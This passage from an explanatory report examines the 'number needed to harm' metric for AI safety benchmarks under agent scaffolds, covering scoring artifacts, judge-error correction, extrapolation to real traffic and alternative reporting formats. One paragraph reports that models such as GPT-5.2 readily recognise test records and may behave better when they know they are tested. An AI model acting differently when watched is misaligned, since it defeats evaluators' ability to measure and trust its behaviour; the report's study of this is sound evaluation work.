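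A pooled safety score is also a weak basis for ranking models. Gringras estimated how well such a ranking would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be nearly worthless or very good. A buyer would learn more from each model's results on the benchmark closest to the intended use.

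## How much of the number comes from scoring and question format?

An NNH is calculated from scores, which can change even when the model's behaviour does not. The scoring program may fail to find an answer in a reply, or a judge may mislabel it. A scaffold can also alter a multiple-choice question so that it no longer works as one. In Gringras's study, these problems barely affect some NNHs and reverse others.

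### Answers the program can't read

In the main results, Gringras counts unreadable multiple-choice answers as unsafe and calls this intention-to-treat scoring. The alternative, per-protocol scoring, leaves them out. The choice matters far more for Gemini under ReAct than for Opus under map-reduce.

| Multiple-choice results | Unreadable counted as unsafe | Unreadable left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct | 63 to harm | 167 to benefit |
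| Claude Opus 4.6, map-reduce | 7 to harm | 9 to harm |

Gemini's result reverses because its unreadable answers rose from 1.0% in direct calls to 3.4% in ReAct. Let s₀ and s₁ be the safe rates among readable answers in the two conditions, and f₀ and f₁ the shares of unreadable answers. When unreadable answers count as unsafe, the drop is

D = (s₀ − s₁)(1 − f₁) + s₀(f₁ − f₀).

The first term is the change in the readable answers, a gain of 0.6 pp for Gemini. The second is the effect of the extra unreadable answers. If about 91% of Gemini's readable direct answers were safe, the second term is 0.91 × 2.4, or 2.2 pp, and subtracting it turns the gain into a drop of 1.6 pp.

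At that safe rate, one more unreadable answer in every hundred would produce an NNH of about 110, even if nothing else about the model changed. The pooled NNHs for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are close to that. For Opus under map-reduce, the choice of rule moves the drop by a similar amount, very roughly 3 pp, but the drop is so large that the NNH hardly changes.

Gemini's unreadable answers probably had little to do with bias or truthfulness. Gringras reached the model through OpenRouter and two of Google's own services. Through OpenRouter, 88 of 2,908 multiple-choice answers (3.0%) were unreadable, compared with 20 of 3,337 (0.6%) through Google's services. The OpenRouter calls had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and 38 of the 335 ReAct answers on BBQ through that service ended with a call of at least 1,000 tokens, so some replies were probably cut off before they reached an answer. An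 operator who sets a higher limit might not see this loss.

The same problem was worse in the March version of the study, where 11.9% of Gemini's ReAct answers were unreadable. The NNH was 14 if those answers counted as unsafe. Otherwise, there was a number needed to benefit of about 1,000.

A program can also find an answer that isn't there, and neither rule catches that. In a side test, Gringras compared CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, on the questions about AI facts. Their scores differed by 48 pp. The scoring program searched for a standalone capital letter, so when a reply began "I can determine that", it took the "I" as the chosen option. CrewAI's replies averaged one character and the OpenAI toolkit's averaged 765, so almost all of these errors were in the OpenAI toolkit's results. Once the program accepted only the letters A to E, the gap shrank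 to 15 pp, which raised the NNH from 2 to 7.

The program for the main study already ignored letters that weren't among an item's options, so it avoided this bug. Gringras found the bug by reading individual replies next to their scores. An evaluator who looked only at the totals could have reported a large and plausible safety difference.

### A judge that makes the same mistakes in both conditions

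XSTest and OR-Bench have no answer key, so a language model judges the replies, and its mistakes also affect the NNH. These mistakes are measured by the judge's sensitivity, which here is the share of truly safe replies it labels safe, and its specificity, the share of truly unsafe replies it labels unsafe.

If the true safe rate is p, the judge reports

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

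The second part comes from unsafe answers that the judge lets through. Subtracting the reported rate in the changed condition from the reported rate in the baseline condition gives

observed drop = true drop × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

provided the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both conditions. The factor in brackets, usually written J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

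Suppose a scaffold lowers the true safe rate from 90% to 85%, an NNH of 20. The judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, so J is 0.75. The observed safe rate is then 87.5% for direct calls (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20) and 83.75% for the scaffold. The observed drop is 3.75 pp, which gives an NNH of 27. When the judge has the same error rates in both conditions and J is between 0 and 1, the observed drop is always smaller than the true drop, so a harmful change looks milder than it is.

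### A judge that treats the conditions differently

Scaffolds often produce longer replies than direct calls, with more visible reasoning, which may make them harder for a judge to classify. If the judge's errors differ between the two conditions, they can shrink a real drop in safety or create an apparent drop where there is none.

The same judge can produce a finite NNH for a scaffold that has no effect. Suppose 90% of answers are truly safe in both conditions, but the judge labels as safe 95% of the safe answers from direct calls and only 93% of those from the scaffold. The reported safe rate then falls from 87.5% to 85.7%, which gives an NNH of 56 even though the scaffold did not make the answers less safe.

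An earlier version of Gringras's study departed from its registered plan and scored XSTest and OR-Bench with a keyword classifier, which searches replies for wording typical of refusals. In one comparison of a scaffold with direct calls, DeepSeek's safe rate fell by 14.2 pp (an NNH of 7) under the keyword classifier but rose by 3.6 pp (a number needed to benefit of 28) under the model judge, Gemini 3 Flash.

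Keyword classifiers tend to mistake long reasoning about a request for partial compliance with it. Scaffolds produce more of that reasoning, so these mistakes are more common in the scaffold conditions. According to Gringras, keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's findings. Across 11,622 replies, keyword scoring agreed with Gemini 3 Flash with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

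The model judge is almost certainly better than a keyword search, but it is unclear how much better. When GPT-5.2 rescored a sample of about 50 answers from each benchmark, agreement with the original scores (kappa) was 0.93 for BBQ and 0.95 for TruthfulQA, where the original scores came from an answer key. For XSTest and OR-Bench it was 0.49. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake, so even a high kappa would not establish the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

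This uncertainty affects ReAct's pooled NNH of 133, because nearly all of that loss comes from XSTest and OR-Bench, where the safe rate fell 5.2 pp from 74.5% in direct calls. If Gemini 3 Flash's sensitivity was about 7 pp lower for ReAct's replies than for direct ones, and its specificity was the same, that could produce the whole drop. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, and the software that removed traces of the scaffold before judging made it less likely, but it can't remove every difference in length and style. Only human labels for a sample of replies from each condition could settle the question.

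### Correcting for the judge

Human labels also make a correction possible. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected safe rate = (reported safe rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The evaluator estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers with trusted labels. In the first example, the reported 87.5% becomes (0.875 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75, or 90%, and the reported 83.75% becomes 85%, which restores the NNH of 20. The paper also gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set, and a way to divide the labelling work that narrows this interval.

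The calibration set for an NNH has to cover each condition separately. In the second example, the scaffold had no effect. An evaluator who calibrated the judge only on direct calls would apply a sensitivity of 95% to both conditions and get corrected safe rates of 90% and 87.6%. The false drop would grow from 1.8 to 2.4 pp, and the NNH would fall from 56 to 42, further from the truth.

Correction also makes estimates less precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as J falls, both for one model's score and for comparisons between models. The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows in proportion to 1/J², so it is about 1.8 times as large when J is 0.75 and four times as large when J is 0.5. The paper also cites earlier work showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the uncorrected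 one.

Dividing by J enlarges the drop and its standard error by the same factor, so the correction can't make a drop distinguishable from zero if it wasn't already. Uncertainty about the judge increases the standard error further.

If the judge's sensitivity is about 95%, estimating how much it differs between two conditions to within 1 pp either way requires about 3,650 truly safe answers with trusted labels in each condition. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 2,900 replies per condition in Gringras's study, so having people label every reply would have taken fewer labels. A calibration set of a few hundred answers can show whether an NNH of 7 is real, but it is too small to do the same for an NNH of 100.

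### Map-reduce hides the options

The largest losses in the study are on BBQ and TruthfulQA. Neither needs a judge, but their multiple-choice format causes a problem because the options usually get lost when map-reduce splits an item. In a sample of prompts, Gringras found option markers in 75 of the 150 that asked the model to split an item, but in only 8 of the 423 that gave a sub-question to a worker, the separate call that answers it.

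The final call includes the options again, but the model has to match them to several partial answers that workers produced without the options. It can lose points at this step even if every partial answer is sensible.

To find out how much this mattered, Gringras built a version of map-reduce that adds the options, and an instruction to consider them, to every worker's prompt. Each model answered 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ items directly, with ordinary map-reduce, and with the new version. The table shows the number of safe answers out of 200 for three of the models, and the NNHs calculated from those counts.

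| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | NNH, map-reduce | NNH, options restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 6 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 13 | 13 |

Opus recovered 29 of the 32 safe answers it had lost, and DeepSeek recovered 40 of 61. Llama 4 had no net recovery, although recoveries on some items may have offset new losses on others. Across the three models, the loss fell from 108 answers to 39, and the NNH rose from about 6 to 15.

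The NNH of 67 for Opus comes from a net difference of three answers. Even if only three items flipped, all from safe to unsafe, the 95% interval for the drop would run from −0.2 to 3.2 pp, so the remaining loss could easily be zero. The evidence for DeepSeek's remaining loss is stronger. The unpaired formula, which usually produces intervals that are too wide for results like these, gives about 2 to 19 pp, or an NNH between 5 and 46.

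A separate test makes it unlikely that longer reasoning alone causes the loss. Five models answered 200 items with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason before answering but keeps the question whole and the options visible. Their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 pp compared with direct calls. On the same items, map-reduce lowered scores by 5.5 to 30 pp.

### The same question with and without options

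Gringras also tested the effect of question format with 220 items, each in a multiple-choice version and an open-ended version that the model answered in its own words. Five models answered both versions, in direct calls and in a scaffold that combined several answers. The items came from three of the safety benchmarks, the questions about AI facts, and MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge.

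The last column treats the multiple-choice format as the baseline and the open-ended format as the change. In the last two rows, which don't measure safety, "harm" means a wrong answer.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Change | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | up 19.6 pp | 5 to benefit |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | up 5.7 pp | 18 to benefit |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | up 4.8 pp | 21 to benefit |
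| AI facts | 77.0% | 76.0% | down 1.0 pp | 100 to harm |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | down 9.2 pp | 11 to harm |

On the three safety benchmarks, the gaps of roughly 5 to 20 percentage points are far larger than the pooled effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold. The format also changed which model had the highest safe rate on sycophancy, from GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice version to Opus on the open-ended one.

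These gaps don't isolate the effect of format, because the scoring changed along with it. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended ones, with different instructions for each benchmark. A lenient judge would raise the safe rate just as a real improvement would.

The checks for leniency are limited. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers that the judge had labelled safe found no mistakes, but with so few answers the true error rate could still be almost 10%, enough to account for the whole BBQ gap. The March version describes this as an expert manual audit, but the October version describes it as an audit by a language model.

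The questions about AI facts served as a control. If the judge were lenient in general, scores should have risen there too, but they fell by 1 pp. This part of the experiment used only ten items, or 100 answers in each format, so the fall is a net difference of one answer. Gringras acknowledges that the result does not establish equivalence and can't rule out leniency on the other benchmarks, which had their own judging instructions.

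The BBQ gap also shrank between versions of the paper, from 16.2 to 4.8 percentage points. The open-ended rate stayed at about 99%, so nearly all of the revision was to the multiple-choice rate. This raised the number needed from 6 to 21.

This experiment can't show what happens when map-reduce workers lose the options, because every call contained the full question and any options. The March version nevertheless used it to explain the map-reduce loss. The scaffold made almost no difference within each format, and Gringras took this as confirmation that map-reduce does harm only by changing the format. In the October version, Gringras accepts the experiment's limitation and relies on the options-restored test instead.

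### The withdrawn "residual NNH"

The March version also tried to separate the map-reduce loss into parts. It attributed the share recovered by restoring the options, between 40% and 89% of the loss depending on the model, to question format. It called the remaining 11% to 60% "genuine alignment effects" and converted it into a "residual NNH", meant to measure the safety loss from splitting up a task after excluding the effect of question format.

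| Model | Headline NNH | Share recovered | Residual NNH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 89% | 67 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 31 | 73% | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 | 64% | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 40% | 12 |

Mistral's residual NNH is lower than its headline NNH. This should have been a warning, because it would mean that part of the loss was larger than the whole. It happened because the headline figures covered all four benchmarks, while the residual figures covered only TruthfulQA and BBQ, where map-reduce causes the largest losses. On those two benchmarks, Mistral's full loss was 14.6 pp, an NNH of 7.

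The residual figures were also much less certain than they looked. The interval for the share Opus recovered ran from 71% to 104%, so the remainder of its 14 pp loss could be anywhere from zero to about 4 pp, an NNH of 25. The split also left out Llama 4 because its loss was judged too small to divide. In the October counts, Llama 4 lost 15 answers in 200 and recovered none, so by the March reasoning its entire loss would be a failure of alignment.

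Better data would not have fixed the split, because restoring the options changes more than the format. The new prompt also tells each worker to consider the options and gives it a good idea of the original question. Some of the recovery may therefore come from partly undoing the division of the task, and the March version would have counted that part as format. Conversely, a worker that sees the options still has to answer a sub-question they weren't written for. If that confuses the worker, the resulting errors are a format problem but are counted in the remainder.

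The errors alone don't show what caused them either. In the October version, 91.9% of map-reduce errors were confidently wrong answers, and a model could give one because it never saw the options or because it lost track of the question. Calling the remainder "alignment" was also unsupported, since a model that combines its partial answers badly hasn't become less inclined to tell the truth.

The October version says that these comparisons can't separate the loss caused by format from the loss caused by reasoning, and it gives no residual NNH. The headline NNH of 14 still measures how scores on these benchmarks change under this scaffold. The October counts give figures of 67 for Opus and 10 for DeepSeek, but these describe a second scaffold, which shows its workers the answer options. An operator choosing between the two versions of map-reduce can compare their NNHs without knowing why one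 does better.

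## Does an NNH of 14 mean one extra failure in every 14 real queries?

An NNH of 14 means one extra failure per 14 queries only on average, and only for items like those on the four benchmarks. For every 1,400 benchmark items, map-reduce produced about 100 more unsafe answers than direct calls. Besides the "every fourteenth query" wording, Gringras defines the NNH as the number of cases a scaffold must process "to observe one additional unsafe response", and has elsewhere called it the number of queries before one additional unsafe response occurs. These definitions describe an average difference as if it were the wait for one extra unsafe response. The word "queries" also suggests user traffic, which the study didn't test.

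### Why it isn't a waiting time

Map-reduce gives an average of 4.4 unsafe answers per 14 benchmark items, and direct calls give 3.4. The one extra failure is the difference between these averages, so we can't identify a particular unsafe answer as the extra one.

The number of queries between extra failures would vary even if map-reduce never made an unsafe answer safe, so that each extra failure was a specific item whose answer it had made unsafe. If each item's answer independently had a 7.3% chance of becoming unsafe, about 35% of batches of 14 would contain no extra failure, and the operator would need about 40 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

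Extra failures also cluster by type of question, with map-reduce's largest losses on TruthfulQA. A user who asks several factual questions in a row could get several extra failures, while another user gets none.

### From benchmark items to traffic

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for predicting real behaviour from a test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent real ones, and a good result must reflect more than the specific prompts tested. Gringras's sample is large enough to measure the map-reduce drop, but its items don't come from real queries. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws a comparison with self-driving cars, where a test covers only certain places, weather and traffic, and any wider conclusion needs more evidence.

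To apply the NNH to traffic, an operator needs to know what share of queries resemble the benchmark items. Let s be that share, D the drop on those queries and R the drop on all the others. Then

drop across all traffic = s × D + (1 − s) × R.

Suppose 1% of queries resemble the benchmark and the scaffold has no effect on the rest, so R is zero. The drop across all traffic is 0.01 × 7.3, or 0.073 pp, and the NNH is about 1,400. A million queries would include 10,000 that resemble the benchmark, and these would produce about 730 extra unsafe answers. The result depends heavily on the share:

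| Share resembling the benchmark | Extra unsafe answers per million queries | NNH per query |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 73 | 14,000 |
| 0.5% | 365 | 2,700 |
| 1% | 730 | 1,400 |
| 5% | 3,650 | 270 |
| 100% | 73,000 | 14 |

With the confidence interval for D, 6.4 to 8.1 pp, the estimate of 730 extra failures ranges only from 640 to 810. The share of queries that resemble the benchmark is usually much less certain. If an operator checks 1,000 random queries and finds that 10 resemble the benchmark, the 95% interval for the share is about 0.5% to 1.8%, which gives between 350 and 1,340 extra failures. Checking 10,000 queries and finding 100 would narrow this range to between 590 and 890.

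The number of extra unsafe answers also depends on which benchmark the queries resemble. The million queries would produce about 1,930 more unsafe answers if the 1% were all like TruthfulQA, and about 840 fewer if the 1% were all like XSTest and OR-Bench.

The assumption that R is zero is the hardest to defend. If the other 99% of queries lost 0.1 pp, they would add 990 unsafe answers, more than the 730 from the queries that resemble the benchmark. If they gained 0.1 pp instead, the scaffold would reduce the total number of unsafe answers by 260. Measuring a difference that small takes more than a million items, so the operator can't safely ignore the rest of the traffic just because no test has found an effect there.

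It is hard even to decide which real queries resemble the benchmark. Part of the loss on BBQ and TruthfulQA comes from the way map-reduce handles answer options, which users rarely include in their questions, so the loss might be smaller for real questions on the same subjects. Wording also matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers used the model Grok-3 to reword harmful queries, and some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

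### Do benchmark differences appear in real use?

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a similar calculation for failure rates. They multiply a model's failure rate on a type of harmful request by how common that type is in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, about a sevenfold difference. Requests for sexual content were also over 100 times as common, so the estimated failures per 100,000 queries are about 1 for self-harm and 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints 120 for sexual content and 1,150 for violence, where the formula gives 900 and 150. The authors may have swapped the two entries.)

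This method assumes that a model fails as often on real requests as on benchmark prompts about the same subject. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides data that can test this assumption. The OpenAI paper compares ChatGPT traffic with a benchmark of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The table shows the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for six of the nine content categories, with numbers needed calculated from the published rates. The changed condition here is a new model, not a scaffold.

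| Category | Unsafe on benchmark | Number needed, benchmark | Unsafe per 100,000 turns in use | Number needed, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2.1% to 5.7% | 28 to harm | 17.8 to 39.0 | 4,700 to harm |
| Sexual content | 3.9% to 6.7% | 36 to harm | 88.7 to 110.2 | 4,700 to harm |
| Harassment | 19.0% to 21.0% | 50 to harm | 56.0 to 63.4 | 14,000 to harm |
| Violence | 9.1% to 16.9% | 13 to harm | 11.4 to 13.7 | 43,000 to harm |
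| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% to 2.9% | 125 to harm | 24.9 to 15.9 | 11,000 to benefit |
| Extremism | 0% to 0% | not finite | 0.8 to 4.6 | 26,000 to harm |

No single factor converts benchmark NNH to NNH in real use for every category. The NNH in real use is about 170 times the benchmark NNH for hate but about 3,400 times for violence. Violence has the lowest NNH on the benchmark and the highest in real use, although the rise in its failure rate in real use is small enough to be chance. For violent wrongdoing, the failure rate moved in opposite directions on the benchmark and in real use.

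Over three model releases, 13 failure rates in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the benchmark correctly predicted the direction of only seven of these changes. Three of the six it missed were for extremism, where it recorded no unsafe answers. The benchmark's prompts were chosen to be difficult, so one with more typical prompts might do better.

Williams and colleagues had more success with a method they call deployment simulation. They take real conversations, stop each one after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. The method predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, but its predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2, and one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted.

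An operator could use the same approach to test a scaffold by running a sample of recorded queries through both the bare model and the scaffold. This would measure the drop across all traffic without estimating s or R, but it would take a lot of queries. Suppose the true NNH is 1,400 and the operator wants the upper limit of its interval to be no more than twice the estimate. If flips occur only among the 1% of queries that resemble the benchmark, at the 14.8% rate in Gringras's comparisons, the test needs about 43,000 queries. If 1% of the remaining queries also flip at random, it needs about 330,000.

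Using real queries also avoids the problem that models can often tell when a benchmark is testing them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it recognised at least 98.9% of the records from every type of test and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, map-reduce could lower its benchmark score just by making the test harder to recognise, since each worker sees only a sub-question. Real users would not experience that loss. Gringras's study can't show whether this happened.

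### A model that starts at 99% safe

An NNH leaves out the baseline rate of unsafe answers. A safety drop of 2 percentage points gives an NNH of 50 whether unsafe answers double from 2% to 4% or rise from 30% to 32%. This is a problem when applying the NNH of 14 to another model, because that figure comes from a baseline where 24.1% of answers were already unsafe.

Suppose a company's model gives unsafe answers to only 1% of its queries. To predict the effect of map-reduce, the company has to assume that some measure of the effect stays the same at the new baseline. The choice of measure changes the answer enormously:

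| Measure assumed to stay the same | Unsafe answers under map-reduce | NNH |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk of an unsafe answer (1.30) | 1.3% | 330 |
| Odds ratio (0.69) | 1.4% | 230 |
| Drop (7.3 pp) | 8.3% | 14 |
| Relative risk of a safe answer (0.90) | 10.5% | 11 |

All four measures describe the same change, from 75.9% safe to 68.6%. They give different results only when applied to a different baseline. The odds ratio of 0.69 comes from the raw pooled rates. Using the regression's odds ratio of 0.64 instead would give an NNH of about 180.

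Gringras's results do not support treating any of these measures as constant. The drop under map-reduce varied widely between models, and the odds ratios calculated from each model's rates range from 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.09 for Gemini 3 Pro. With a baseline of 99% safe responses, an odds ratio of 0.40 would mean an NNH of 68, and one of 1.09 would mean a small benefit.

A model with a very high safe rate in direct calls can still lose a lot under map-reduce. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, those with higher safe rates in direct calls tended to lose more (a rank correlation of −0.41, with a p-value of 0.0495). Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since the baseline is also used to calculate the loss, and a model near 100% has almost no room to improve. On the BBQ questions that the text doesn't settle, DeepSeek chose a biased answer 2.7% of the time in direct calls and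 28.9% under map-reduce, an NNH of about 4.

The company would therefore have to test its own model in its own scaffold. If it can't, it could report the table's full range of 11 to 330, though that would help little in deciding whether to use map-reduce.

### What one failure is worth

The NNH counts all failures equally, regardless of severity. If one scaffold causes 73 extra wrong trivia answers per 1,000 queries and another causes 73 extra sets of dangerous instructions, both have an NNH of 14. Needless refusals also count as failures, so a scaffold could have a low NNH only because it makes a model too cautious.

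Gringras did not test whether scaffolds make models more useful for developing weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, or more likely to deceive their operators. These are the worst outcomes, and we can't estimate the NNH for any of them from an NNH of 14 on the existing benchmarks.

Most safety benchmarks have the same limitation. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

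An unsafe answer also doesn't always lead to harm. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a rough estimate of the legal costs of copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo. They assume a platform with 3.6 million queries a year, 1% of them attempts to get around the model's restrictions, and a failure rate of 0.6% on those attempts, which gives 216 failures a year. If 0.2% of failures lead to legal action, there would be one case every two or three years. With average damages of about $32,000, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year. Under their high-severity assumption of $2.9 million per case, the same 216 failures would cost about 90 times as much.

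Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, argue that evaluators should look at a model's worst answers as well as its average. They had three AI judges score 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, then compared each model's average risk score with its average on the worst 5% of prompts. They report that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases, but their main table contains no such pair. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, have averages of 0.46 and 0.45 and worst-case scores of 3.5 and 3.8. The two measures rank the 11 models almost identically, so the results are only weak evidence that averages hide severe failures in these models, though a scaffold could still affect the two measures differently. The scores also don't estimate how often real harm occurs.

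### Answers, conversations and agent runs

The NNH of 14 is measured in answers, but an operator may care more about conversations or agent runs, in which a model takes many steps to complete a task. This mismatch is common, since Yu and colleagues found that 68% of safety benchmarks use single exchanges.

Suppose a change raises the chance of an unsafe answer from 1% to 2%, an NNH of 100 answers. If a run contains k answers and failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in the run is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance for each answer. The NNH in runs then depends on their length:

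| Answers per run | Runs with a failure, before | Runs with a failure, after | NNH in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 11 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 86.7% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | almost 100% | 23,000 |

As runs get longer, the NNH falls at first because each run has more chances to fail, then rises steeply because nearly every run would contain a failure even without the change. Here the change adds ten unsafe answers to the average run of 1,000 queries, but its NNH of 23,000 runs makes it look harmless.

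Failures in a conversation are unlikely to be independent. A model that gives way to a user's opinion once may keep doing so, because its earlier answer is part of the input for its next one. If failures were perfectly linked, so that the answers in a conversation were either all safe or all unsafe, the NNH would be 100 conversations whatever their length. For conversations of ten answers, the NNH could be close to 11 or close to 100, depending on how strongly failures are linked, which a benchmark of single answers doesn't measure.

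## What should be reported with it, or instead of it?

Gringras recommends the NNH partly on the grounds that operators can understand it without special training. Medical researchers have tested how well people understand its counterpart, the number needed to treat, and their results give that argument little support.

### How well people understand it

Root and Smeeth say that lay people have trouble interpreting the number needed to treat and should get a different measure, citing a 2005 randomised trial by Halvorsen and Kristiansen. For doctors, they cite a 2002 study of Danish general practitioners and conclude that research hasn't shown the number to be easier to understand than the absolute difference in risk.

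A later review, *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, describes a study in which 80% of participants accepted the benefit of a drug regardless of its number needed to treat. If they had understood the number, fewer should have accepted the drug when the number was high. Some of those who did not accept the benefit had also misread the number. The review advises against using it with the public.

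People reason better with natural frequencies, which are counts out of a fixed group, such as 12 patients in 100. *Communicating study results to our patients* reports an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 1 of 24 physicians solved a clinical problem stated in probabilities, and 16 of 24 solved it when it was stated in natural frequencies. The experiment didn't compare either format with the number needed to treat. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses* cites a systematic review that favours natural frequencies for most patients and health professionals, and suggests the number needed to treat for readers who already know it.

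A different problem with relative risks is that they make effects look large. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* notes that this affects health professionals as well as lay people. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, researchers asked general practitioners to imagine being a patient and deciding whether to take a drug. Of the doctors told that the drug cut the risk of cardiovascular death over ten years by 50%, 90 of 132 (68%) said yes, compared with only 25 of 136 (18%) of those told that it raised the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both descriptions fit the same drug, with a number needed to treat of 100.

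The second wording also gave the doctors the baseline, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. It still suggests how much a developer could gain by choosing the format.

All of these readers were patients, doctors or members of the public. People who evaluate AI systems may be more comfortable with reciprocals, and they aren't deciding whether to take a drug themselves. Researchers could easily test this by showing each evaluator the map-reduce result in one of several formats, then asking how many more unsafe answers to expect in 10,000. Without such a test, calling the NNH intuitive is only an opinion. The same is true in medicine, where *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH in early breast cancer* calls it intuitive without testing any readers.

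### One data set, several measures

The results of Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues for Qwen3-30B show how the alternatives differ. The model gave 6 unsafe responses to 472 harmful requests when it ran its usual 8 experts. The table compares that baseline with runs using 4 and 2 experts.

| Measure | 4 experts | 2 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 6 to 12 | 6 to 149 |
| Drop, with 95% interval | 1.27 pp (−0.04 to 2.58) | 30.3 pp (26.0 to 34.6) |
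| Extra unsafe responses per 1,000 | 13 (0 to 26) | 303 (260 to 346) |
| NNH | 79 (NNTH 39 to ∞ to NNTB 2,700) | 3.3 (2.9 to 3.8) |
| Relative risk of an unsafe response | 2.0 | 25 |
| Odds ratio for an unsafe response | 2.0 | 36 |
| Flips to unsafe, flips to safe | 8, 2 | 147, 4 |

The relative risk and the odds ratio both make the change to 4 experts look serious. Unsafe responses doubled, which matters if the operator's limit on them is strict, but the net increase was six responses. Relative risks also can't be compared across tests with different baselines. In Gringras's pooled results, map-reduce has a relative risk of only 1.3, yet it added 73 unsafe responses per 1,000, more than five times as many as running 4 experts. The relative risk is undefined if the baseline has no unsafe responses.

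The odds ratio is close to the relative risk when failures are rare, but with 2 experts the odds ratio is 36 and the relative risk is 25. Readers who mistake an odds ratio for a relative risk will therefore overestimate the change. Odds ratios are useful in a regression but are a poor choice for the main reported result.

The drop is easy to average, has an ordinary interval and can be zero, but it doesn't show the baseline or flips that cancel out. The flip counts show those flips, but counts of 8 and 2 could come from 50 requests or 50,000. An evaluator can fix these problems by reporting four numbers: the number of requests, the number of unsafe answers in the baseline condition, and the two flip counts. Readers can use them to calculate every measure in the table.

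### Extra failures per 1,000

Root and Smeeth point out that the main attraction of the number needed to treat, its use of patients instead of abstract probabilities, doesn't require a reciprocal. A risk reduction of 5 percentage points can become "five fewer adverse outcomes per 100 people treated". For a benchmark, the evaluator multiplies the drop by 1,000:

| Scaffold | NNH | Extra unsafe answers per 1,000 |
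|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce | 14 (12 to 16) | 73 (64 to 81) |
| Multi-agent | 119 (67 to 500) | 8.4 (2 to 15) |
| ReAct | 133 (83 to 500) | 7.5 (2 to 12) |

Both columns count answers, but the right-hand one is easier to use. A larger number there means more harm. The multi-agent scaffold and ReAct differ by less than one answer in 1,000, which is easy to recognize as trivial, whereas their numbers needed to harm, 119 and 133, look like different results. If the drop is zero, the right-hand count is zero instead of infinite.

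A fixed denominator also fits the advice in *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence*, which found that people compare figures more easily when the denominators match and are round numbers like 100 or 1,000. The NNH's denominator varies. The same review found that people perceive an event as less likely when a ratio is written with small numbers, such as 1 in 10, than with larger ones. "73 in 1,000" may therefore sound worse than "1 in 14", so an evaluator should use one format for every scaffold and model.

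Root and Smeeth also like the "five fewer" wording because it prompts the reader to ask "five fewer than what?" The evaluator can answer in the same sentence by reporting that 314 answers in 1,000 were unsafe under map-reduce, compared with 241 in 1,000 in direct calls. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, a trial about statin decisions, cites evidence that people judge a treatment more accurately from the percentages with and without it than from a relative reduction.

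### Taking the reciprocals first

*Reduction in number to treat versus number needed to treat* proposes a measure that keeps the reciprocal but changes the order of the calculation. The NNT subtracts one rate from the other and then inverts the result. The reduction in number to treat (RNT) inverts each rate and then subtracts:

RNT = 1/p₀ − 1/p₁,

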